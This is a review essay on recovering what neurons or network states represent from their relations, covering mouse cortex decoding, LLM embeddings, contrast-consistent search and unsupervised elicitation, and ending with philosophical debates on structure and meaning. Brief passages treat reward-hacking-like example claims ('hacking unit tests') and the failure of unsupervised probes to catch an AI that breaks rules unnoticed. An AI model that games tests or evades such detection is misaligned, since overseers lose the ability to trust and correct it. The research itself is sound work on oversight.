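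Lässig found something close to this in the mouse, using eight classes. To isolate the symmetric part of the table, he replaced each correlation with the average over all pairs of classes separated by the same angle. He then tried to match the classes in one half of the neurons to those in the other half. With the averaged table, he matched 11% of the classes correctly, close to the 12.5% expected by chance, but the matching was always correct up to a rotation or reflection. With the original table, the true labelling fit best.

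The departure from symmetry made up 29% of the variation in the table and was nearly the same in random halves of the neurons (correlation 0.94). In the primary visual cortex, which supplied 73% of the labelled neurons, the main departure was that neurons preferring angles near 90° had unusually similar responses. Their average correlation was 1.77 times that of neurons sharing any other orientation. As in the invented table, this difference distinguishes 0° from 90° much better than the two diagonals from each other, which fits the pattern of errors.

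The best test would be to remove this feature from the recordings and see whether decoding fails. Lässig tried this by subtracting from each correlation an amount that depended on the two neurons' true orientations. But this added information about those orientations to the table, and decoding improved, so he discarded the result and simulated neurons instead. When the simulated relations were symmetric, the decoder recovered the arrangement of the orientations but not the absolute angles. Its mean error was 54°, which fell to 30° after the best rotation or reflection. Adding neurons that preferred horizontal or vertical, or making such neurons more selective, rarely helped. When neurons that preferred angles near 90° shared an extra response, the decoder recovered the absolute angles in all 15 runs, with errors of 2° to 4°.

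The simulation shows that the decoder could rely on the similarity among the 90° neurons, but not that it does. A symmetric peak at 90° can't explain errors that small, because it would leave 45° and 135° interchangeable. The shared response was partly random, so it presumably also contained accidental asymmetries that were the same for the training and test neurons.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

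More neurons prefer horizontal and vertical orientations than diagonal ones, so a decoder could reduce its error just by guessing horizontal or vertical. When Lässig used equal numbers of neurons from each orientation class, the error was 27°, only slightly higher than before. Guessing the average orientation for each recording session or brain area gave an error of about 39°. The decoder also received three summary statistics for each neuron, such as its mean correlation with the others, but removing them raised the error by only about 1°.

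The choice of movie clips mattered more. When the test correlations came from different parts of the movie than the training correlations, the error rose from 25° to 34°, so some of what the decoder had learned was specific to the clips. Lässig repeated the test on a "digital twin", a model fitted to the same neurons, which gives noise-free responses to much more footage. The error barely changed in the twin, from 20.2° to 20.7°, which suggests that longer recordings would make the decoder less dependent on the clips.

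### Reading an unfamiliar brain

In the MICrONS data, one half of a mouse's neurons served as the labelled reference for the other half. A harder test is to read the content of neurons in an animal whose data was not used in training. Lässig tried this with 33 mice from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of recordings. The correlations came from responses to moving stripes, because correlations from responses to natural movies contained almost no information about orientation.

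The mean error was 43° when each sample of neurons came from a single new mouse, which was not measurably better than always making the same guess. It was between 35° and 38° when the samples mixed neurons from several new mice. Mixing is only possible because all the mice saw the same 40 patterns of stripes, so neurons in different brains can be compared pattern by pattern. The shared patterns are a form of outside information, much like anchors.

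Lässig attributes the failure on single animals to a lack of variety in training. Each mouse supplied only 171 to 633 neurons, so samples of 128 neurons from the same mouse overlapped heavily. The MICrONS results partly support this explanation. When each sample was restricted to one recording session of about 1,000 neurons, the error rose to 31°, still well below that of a constant guess. But those neurons came from the same mouse as the training neurons. The study doesn't show that orientation can be read from the relations inside one unfamiliar brain.

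Even within one mouse, a decoder can recover the right arrangement but assign the wrong angles. Lässig trained three decoders on the digital twin of the primary visual cortex and tested them on another visual area. Their errors were 58°, 33° and 32°. After the best rotation or reflection, all three had an error of 32°, so the first decoder's extra error came from rotating or reflecting the whole circle of angles.

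### What else might a decoder use?

A trained decoder can use anything in its input that helps to predict the label, and a good score doesn't show which information it used. Lässig found an example when decoding receptive fields, the parts of the screen to which neurons respond. In new mice, the predictions followed each animal's average position fairly well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.71, but were almost unrelated to where a neuron's receptive field lay relative to others in the same mouse. The decoder had learned the average position for the recorded patch of brain and very little about individual neurons. Lässig checked for the same problem within the MICrONS mouse by subtracting each session's average, and the results hardly changed.

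The weights of artificial networks also reveal much besides what each neuron represents. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) found traces of the training settings in the weights of image classifiers. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reported that a few simple statistics of the weights could rank networks by accuracy almost perfectly. In *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025), a simple statistical classifier used the weights of small networks to identify what they had learned to recognise, and was right 72% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

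Such shortcuts are less of a concern for the digit experiment. Knowing how a network was trained doesn't reveal which of its ten neurons stands for a 7, though it might help a decoder interpret the similarities. The transformer also performed at chance on untrained networks, so the answer wasn't left in the data after shuffling. Matching, which learns only an average table, did even better than the transformer.

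A more serious limitation is that both methods assume the network classifies digits and that each output neuron stands for a different one. Lässig argues that a decoder could infer such context, because a transformer could tell networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy was 99.8% for dropout networks and 84% for ordinary ones. But the transformer had been trained to choose between those two datasets, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar task.

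### Is there anything comparable for large language models?

The closest counterpart to the ten digit neurons is a language model's output layer, which has one weight vector for each token (a word or part of a word). These vectors can't all be equally similar to one another. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) explains that this perfectly symmetric arrangement is possible only if the number of classes, here tokens, exceeds the number of dimensions by at most one. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions. The resulting differences in similarity help with matching only if they are consistent across models.

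Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that the similarities between tokens' vectors often match across models of different sizes in the same family. They computed the similarities among 20,000 tokens in each model and compared them between models. The similarities between output-layer vectors correlated strongly within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but less so within Gemma 2. Some Llama 3 models have separate vectors for reading a token and for predicting it, and in those models only the similarities between prediction vectors agreed well.

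Lee and colleagues knew which token was which, so their results don't show whether a search could find the pairs. The failure to match colours in LAB showed that a strong correlation isn't enough to find them. The models in each family also probably learned from much of the same text. In *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) identified disguised tokens from relational structure, but the relations came from which tokens occur together in text, not from a model's neurons.

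Tokens already have known names, so it would be more useful to identify what the neurons in a model's hidden layers represent. Existing methods solve parts of this problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) pairs units in two models by their incoming and outgoing weights. Finding the best pairing is NP-hard, so the method improves the pairing one layer at a time. It can show that two units correspond, but we can use this to learn what one unit represents only if we already know what the other does.

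Other methods use inputs or words as anchors. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pairs neurons across language models if they respond similarly to the same text. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) finds the tokens most closely associated with parts of a neuron's weights and has a language model describe what those tokens have in common. This second method does read a neuron's content from its relations, but only from relations to tokens whose meanings are already known.

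Repeating Lässig's digit experiment on hidden neurons would be much harder. A hidden layer in a large model has thousands of neurons, far too many to try every order. There is also no list of concepts with exactly one neuron for each. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, in which case no single name would be correct.

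## Can a concept be found from a description of its logical relations?

In most of the work above, researchers learned what a network's states or neurons stood for by comparing them with a labelled reference. Without such a reference, it might be enough to describe the concept by relations it must satisfy, then search the network for a feature that satisfies them.

### Ramsey sentences

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to state a scientific theory without its technical terms. The method is to replace each term with a variable and state only that something plays the term's role. In Hänni's toy theory, electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. The theory's Ramsey sentence is "There are properties X and Y such that everything with X has Y, things with Y tickle you, and things with X cause lightning." The property of being an electron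 is then whichever X makes these statements most nearly true.

Hänni's team proposed applying this to neural networks by turning the relations into a loss, a number that is low when the relations hold across many inputs, and looking for the features with the lowest loss. In a network that predicts how a physical system evolves, for example, energy should stay constant over time but differ between systems. In a game-playing network that searches over moves, the value of the current position should equal the value of the best available move. The team had not yet run these experiments, but they saw the truth search of Burns and colleagues as a working example of the idea.

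### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts from the paired statements described earlier, $x_i^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ with the answer "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" representation from each "Yes" representation, and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the adjusted representation and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

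The subtraction is necessary because a probe could otherwise satisfy the rule perfectly by detecting only the final word. If it gave every "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and every "No" statement a probability of 0, its probabilities would always be consistent but would not depend on the question.

Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

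The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would allow a probe to output 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets with language models that are now outdated. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after an adjustment to make both answers equally common) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put absurd wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the model represented the truth even when its output was false, because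 correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. The unfamiliar prompt may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods.

### Which side is true?

Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$. The consistency loss stays the same, because the quantity inside the square only changes sign:

$$(1-p(x_i^+)) - p(x_i^-) = -\left[p(x_i^+) - (1-p(x_i^-))\right].$$

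If the two probabilities add up to one, the swap just exchanges them, so the confidence loss stays the same too. Otherwise the original loss changes a little. For the pair 0.9 and 0.2, it falls from 0.05 to 0.02. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to a quirk in the formula, which counts probabilities near 0 as confident but not those near 1. The paper makes the symmetry exact by taking the smallest of $p(x_i^+)$, $p(x_i^-)$, $1-p(x_i^+)$ and $1-p(x_i^-)$. The loss for the same pair is then 0.02 both before and after the swap.

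One outside fact, such as a statement known to be true, can break this symmetry. But the probe may be wrong about that statement. At 71% accuracy, one randomly chosen question would point the wrong way 29% of the time. A majority vote over eleven labelled questions would reduce this to about 7%, if the errors are independent.

Burns and colleagues suggest using the word "and" to work out which side of a probe is true and which is false. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side that the joined statement falls on is therefore the false side. This requires no labelled statements, but the model must represent the truth of combined statements. The researcher must also know that "and" doesn't mean "or", because swapping truth and falsehood throughout logic turns each word into the other.

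### Any yes-or-no property will do

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the ambiguity extends to any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A detector can give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement a probability of 0 when the number is even, and do the reverse when it is odd. The probabilities in each pair then add up to one and every answer is confident, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value and the same as for a perfect detector of truth.

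Their second theorem extends this to probes that aren't perfect. With the corrected loss, we can swap $p$ and $1-p$ for any set of questions while leaving the others alone, and the total doesn't change. For 600 questions, the size of a typical training set in the original study, that gives $2^{600}$ sets of answers with the same loss. The reason is that the loss compares each statement only with its own negation. No relation connects one question to another, so each pair can be flipped separately, and every such flip is an automorphism of the structure. (The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to purely structural descriptions of the world in 1928.)

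Only the probe ties the questions together, because it must use one direction in the model's activity for all of them. This constraint may rule out most of the $2^{600}$ possibilities, and the theorems don't show that training would ever find those that remain. But the result then depends on which directions are prominent in the activity, and the logic doesn't guarantee that truth is one of them.

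### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distractions to the prompts. Their main tests used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews that the probe had to classify as positive or negative. They compared CCS with two standard methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and clustering, which sorts the pairs into two groups. Both methods look for the largest differences between the paired representations and ignore the probability rules.

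In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The two standard methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS runs, some perfectly. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model's activity did contain the right answer.

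A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. All the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned version of another model was less affected, except when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than tracking what she believed.

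Farquhar and colleagues also tested an opinion that Alice never stated directly. The prompts explained that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. The CCS runs differed only in their random starting point, but almost half of them gave the answer Alice would have given on new texts about companies. The standard methods mostly gave the right answer. Burns and colleagues had run CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues reported all fifty of their runs, so their results don't show how well choosing the run with the lowest loss would have worked.

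Without any distraction, CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain. In the original study, their accuracies were close, at 71.2% for CCS and 70.1% for PCA. The probability rules therefore seem to have contributed little. Most of the success came from constructing pairs of statements that differ mainly in which one is true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that CCS still needs someone to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

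One response is to remove the distractions before searching. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) note in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the usual normalisation removes only the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and that the next most prominent need not be knowledge. They therefore sort the pairs into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. This can remove a distraction that forms clusters, such as Banana and Shed, but the search still returns the most prominent remaining difference.

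### Utility has the same problem

Hänni also considers how to find a model's utilities. If a lottery leads to A with probability $q$ and to B otherwise, its utility should be

$$u(\text{lottery}) = q\,u(A) + (1-q)\,u(B).$$

Showing a model many lotteries and searching for a feature that obeys this rule would not be enough to identify utility, because the expected value of any quantity obeys it. If A brings 10 mm of rain on average and B brings 20 mm, a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B brings an average of 0.3×10 + 0.7×20 = 17 mm. A feature that tracked expected rainfall would therefore pass the test, even in a model that assigned no utility to rain.

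Searching for preferences between lotteries doesn't solve the problem, because other rankings also satisfy the standard axioms of rational preference, such as transitivity. Ranking lotteries by expected rainfall satisfies them, and so does the reverse ranking. Reversing the ranking is the same kind of swap as exchanging truth and falsehood.

Hänni acknowledges this limitation and suggests using prompts or further training to make utility more prominent in the model. A more ambitious idea in the same essay is to write down how beliefs and goals together lead to actions, then search for features that fit all three. This would at least exclude rainfall if the model's choices had nothing to do with rain.

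### Would more relations help?

For truth, Hänni proposes adding the other rules of logic. The probabilities should respect inferences such as modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". They should also obey the laws of probability, including

$$P(A) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B).$$

This equation rules out swapping truth and falsehood, because replacing every probability with one minus itself turns the left side into $1-P(A)$ and the right side into $2-P(A)$.

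We can use "and", "or" and "not" to build 16 logically distinct statements from two unrelated claims, such as that cats are mammals and that Mars has two moons. These form eight pairs of a statement and its negation, so the negation rule alone allows $2^8 = 256$ ways to label them true or false. All the rules of logic together allow only four, one for each combination of truth values for the two claims. The rules can't determine which of the four is correct, because a world in which cats are mammals and Mars has no moons is as consistent as the real one.

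Farquhar and colleagues expect the lasting difficulty to be that a language model can represent other people's beliefs, which may be just as coherent as the truth. Stronger rules would exclude bananas and sheds, but a search for a coherent set of beliefs might still find superstitions or the views of a political group, culture or famous person, because representing these helps the model predict text on the internet.

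Hänni points out a practical obstacle: "if" is ambiguous in ordinary language, so a model may not interpret a sentence the way the logical rule requires. Hänni suggests starting with simpler statements, such as that a famous building's height lies between two values. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes a more direct check of negation, which measures whether a CCS probe stays consistent when a statement is rephrased in the opposite form. Passing that test would show that a probe handles negation, but not that it has identified the concept of truth.

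*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used statements about which country a city is in, with and without negation, and found three directions at right angles to each other in the language model Llama 2 that together encode truth and negation. One depends on whether the underlying claim is true, regardless of any "not", and another on whether the sentence contains a negation. The direction for negation reverses whenever a statement is negated, just as truth does, so the negation rule alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

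### Searching only among learned features

Ramsey's method allows strange meanings that happen to fit a theory. Hänni proposes avoiding these by searching only among the features that a network has learned because they are useful for its task. A property like having an even number of letters would probably not be among them. If a short description of a few relations were then enough to pick out a concept, that concept would have to be a natural one for the model. If finding a concept takes thousands of labelled examples, there is much weaker evidence that it is natural for the model.

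But CCS searches all directions in a layer's activity, and when Hänni wrote, nobody had a reliable list of a model's features. Sparse autoencoders now produce such lists, though not necessarily complete ones. Even a complete list might contain many truth-like features. Burns has suggested that there would be few enough to examine one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it, given how many people's beliefs a model might represent. Nobody has counted them. If there were only five, a few labelled examples on which they differ could be enough to identify the right one, but if there were thousands, it would take many more.

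### Coherence across many statements

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, link the questions together, which CCS does not. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a pretrained language model can predict from one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D),$$

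where $P$ is the model's probability for a label when the prompt contains the other examples, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely under the model, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck.

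Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one claim in each of the two pairs of opposites should be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The model groups honesty with correct code, which leaves two. These two fit the logical relations equally well, but one labels lying and hacking harmless. The pretrained model makes that one less likely because it has learned what "harmless" means.

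The table compares the percentage of correct answers from models trained on ICM's labels and models trained on labels from people or benchmarks. The last column shows the percentage for CCS when the correct answers are used to choose the best layer and the better of the two orientations.

| Task | ICM | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
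| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

People guessed the author's gender correctly only about 60% of the time, so in that task ICM drew out an ability that human labellers lacked. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei later applied ICM to moral judgements on three datasets, where it outperformed both pretrained models and chatbots. But when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that rule.

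### Where does the information come from?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such methods can work without labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a pretrained model:

$$\log P(y_1) + \log P(y_2 \mid y_1) + \log P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2) + \dots$$

ICM uses a close variant of this sum, in which each label is predicted from all the others. The most coherent answers are the set to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the supervision comes from the model's training. Qiu and colleagues proved that the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy comes from using the source of probabilities closest to the process that generated the data. They stress that this doesn't prove that coherence beats other methods in practice. In matching terms, the pretrained model is the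 reference structure, and its labels were learned from human text.

Much simpler methods can also use this reference. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gain from giving a model many correctly labelled examples instead of none. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples and removing contradictions recovered 83% to 100%. A full search for the most coherent labels may therefore be unnecessary on these benchmarks.

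They also found a serious flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to share a label if their correct labels were the same, and to have different labels otherwise, which reveals part of the solution. For example, once a model recognises one obviously false answer, the rule correctly labels every other false answer to that question. The 90.9% in the table therefore relied on information from the correct labels.

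When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the Alpaca data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. Someone without correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop. The team's simpler methods worked better, but when the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods improved it by much less or not at all.

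### Harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier benchmarks were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. They tested CCS, PCA, repeated prompting with a model's own predictions, and several other methods, but not ICM itself, on data without these advantages.

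More prominent distractions did more harm. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. They usually lost less than five with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense. Nearly all the methods sorted statements from politicians and other public figures by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

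The methods also did poorly when one kind of example was rare or absent in training. Canavan and colleagues trained them on computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested whether they ranked malicious commands below safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no method trained on these commands scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with the larger of two models but 0.67 with the smaller. Unbalanced training data did not always lower performance, though. On maths problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all were right.

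The methods also failed to identify questions without a factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political value judgements, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the judgements as to the maths.

Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped but never solved these problems reliably. Canavan and colleagues worry most about uses in which nobody can check the answers, such as detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. In these cases, a method that had learned the wrong concept could fail without anyone finding out until harm had been done.

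## Does the same place in a structure mean the same concept?

Suppose a method paired every state of one network with a state of another so that all the relations agreed. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether this kind of match shows that the paired states stand for the same concept, and much of the argument is about which relations should count.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we can infer that their causes are ordered by some property, but not what that property is like in itself. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

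One of his examples is a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle, with lines between neighbours, have the same structure, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

Any four things, such as a spoon, a river, the number seven and last Tuesday, have the same structure as the four people under some relation. To construct one, we can write their names around a circle and define a relation that holds only between neighbours. Four things form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which pairs are related, and we can define a relation for each of them in the same way. If someone reports only that some relation arranges certain things in a circle, we learn only how many things there are.

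The same trick works for any structure $W$ and any set $C$ with as many members as $W$. We pair each member $x$ of $C$ with a different member $f(x)$ of $W$, in any way, and say that $x$ and $y$ are related exactly when $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are related in $W$. This gives $C$ the structure $W$. It also works for tables of similarities, if we give each pair in $C$ the similarity between its partners in $W$.

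Newman thought that ruling out made-up relations would not save Russell's view, because a real relation could always take the place of a made-up one. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the pairs it holds between. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that joins a to each of the others and joins no other pair. "Named by letters of different alphabets" does this, and it is more than a list of pairs. Russell's defender would have to exclude it as unimportant, but Newman answered that nobody can compare the importance of relations when all they know is which pairs each one holds between.

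Newman concluded that Russell needed at least one relation that we know directly, such as closeness in space and time. Most readers take Russell's April 1928 letter to Newman as a concession, though Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text. The philosopher Holger Lyre has since applied a version of Newman's answer to the brain. According to Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Lyre argues that the sense organs carry over certain spatial and temporal relations into neural activity, so at least those relations aren't arbitrary.

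David Lewis gave a more general reply in the 1980s. He held that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities and differences in the world, however anyone describes it. Counting only natural relations rules out those invented to fit a structure. But this relies on a further fact about the world, because the structure doesn't specify which relations are natural. Lewis was prepared to accept something close to an idea that Newman had considered and called absurd, that importance is a basic quality of things.

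### Does measured similarity count?

Cosine similarity avoids the simplest version of Newman's objection because it is a definite relation, and Newman accepted that a claim about the structure of a definite relation is informative. A researcher who chooses the layer and the formula in advance may find that two similarity matrices don't agree, so agreement is a discovery.

Agreement means less when researchers have more freedom to transform a network's representations before comparing them. Kornblith and colleagues' result on invertible linear maps implies an extreme case. If we may apply any such map to a layer with 768 units before computing similarities, we can give up to 768 inputs almost any similarity matrix, as long as none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others. We would therefore learn nothing about the network from finding a map that makes 500 such vectors match human similarity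 ratings, unless the same map also worked for inputs that weren't used to choose it.

A relation can be well defined and still make no difference to the network. Suppose a layer has two units and later layers use only the first. Three inputs produce the states (1, 5), (−1, 5) and (1, −5). The first two states have a cosine similarity of 0.92, although later layers receive opposite values from them. The first and third have a similarity of −0.92, although later layers receive the same value from both.

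Cosine similarity is easier to defend as a real relation in text-embedding models, because their training rewards placing similar texts close together and search systems rank texts by it. For hidden layers, the same claim would need evidence that changing the similarity between two states changes what the network does with them. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, similarly say that a single neural response should not only carry information about a feature but also be "functional", meaning that later processing uses it.

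### Meaning as a position in a space

Paul Churchland proposed that a state's meaning depends on its position in a space, and that nearby states have similar meanings. In his simplified example, each face is a point in a three-dimensional space whose axes are features such as nose width. He thought the real space for faces probably has at least twenty dimensions.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this explains similarity only between concepts in the same space. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) gives the example of two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara, so the first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks. Churchland's theory includes no rule for how much two people's spaces can differ in this way while the people still share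 a concept.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the axes don't have to match. They correlated the distances between states in one network with those in the other, much as representational similarity analysis later did, so the networks could have different numbers of units. (They published a longer account in 2000.)

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the colours in different formats, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three formats encoded measurements of the light reflected at 12 wavelengths. The fourth gave only the sample's position in a list sorted by colour. Networks with the same format had correlations above 0.87, and those with different light-based formats had correlations above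 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 when they used the same format. But the correlation between networks using light measurements and networks using list positions was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

The result shows that spaces with different numbers of dimensions can be compared. Laakso and Cottrell knew which sample had produced each state, so the result doesn't show that any colour can be identified from the distances. All the networks also had to learn the same five categories, which alone could make their distances similar.

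Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded. The axes of Churchland's face space are properties of faces, while the axes of Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are units in a network. Similar patterns of activity in those units might have different contents, and Fodor and Lepore complain that Churchland never argues otherwise.

They also describe two people who place rocks at the same point on three scales, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. One of them has a further scale for how alive things are, and considers rocks more alive than turtles. If we compare only the three shared scales, we miss this difference. The example is a problem for Churchland's suggestion of finding one space inside another, but less of a problem for comparing distances. If a rock and a brick are 3 units apart on the shared scales and 4 units apart on the extra one, their full distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 rather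 than 3, so comparing distances reveals the disagreement about rocks.

Distances can't establish how similar two states must be to count as the same. Fodor and Lepore argue that explanations of meaning and behaviour depend on sameness. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his condition is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Likewise, two states that are close together in a network may differ in the respect that matters.

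### Matching concepts without sharing them exactly

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, suggest that two people's concepts need only correspond, not be identical. Suppose Joan thinks mushrooms grow from spores and John thinks they grow from seeds. Their concepts of a mushroom differ but still correspond, because each relates to its owner's other concepts in much the same way. Correspondence is also stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but his concept of a crocodile is a better match for hers.

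They built an algorithm, ABSURDIST, to find such correspondences. It gives every possible pair of concepts a score between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5, and repeatedly adjusts each score according to

$$N = \alpha E + \beta R - \chi I.$$

Here $E$ is any outside evidence for the pair, and $I$ is competition from other pairs that include either concept. The relational support $R$ is high when the two concepts lie at similar distances from other concepts that already seem to match. With $\alpha = 0$, the algorithm uses only relations.

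Goldstone and Rogosky tested the algorithm on random points in a plane and slightly displaced copies of them. With 0.3% noise, it matched every point in fewer than half of the runs with three points, but in 74% with five and 92% with fifteen. Runs that failed at this noise level usually produced no matches at all, so the algorithm may have failed on small systems that weren't truly ambiguous. With twice the noise, it no longer did better on larger systems. It matched every point in 23% of runs with three points and 17% with fifteen, although chance alone would almost never match all fifteen.

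Outside information helped match more points than it identified directly, because each correct pair makes others easier to find. In systems of fifteen points with the higher noise, relations alone matched 31% of the points on average. Fixing one correct pair in advance raised this well above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if it had helped only that pair. In another test, matching by relations worked better than comparing the points' coordinates directly, and weighting the two equally worked best. Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that relations and links to the outside world strengthen each other, and that theories of meaning needn't choose between them.

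They also point out that their algorithm can match Joan's concept of a mushroom to John's without revealing that either concept has anything to do with mushrooms. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols that the learner didn't understand.

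According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's solution was to ground a basic set of symbols in what the senses can distinguish and classify, and build the rest by combining them. Someone who already spoke English could perhaps match the Chinese dictionary to an English one by structure alone, but the meanings would come from that person's English. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum also relied on outside knowledge when they argued that one could rename everything in a huge database of facts G001, G002 and so on, and still work out the original names "using our knowledge of the world".

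*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed his objection only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by rules. A vision network has links to the outside world, because pictures of cats cause its states for cats. Reducing those states to a similarity matrix removes the links from the description but not from the network, so the states may still have definite contents even if matching fails.

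### Could your red be my green?

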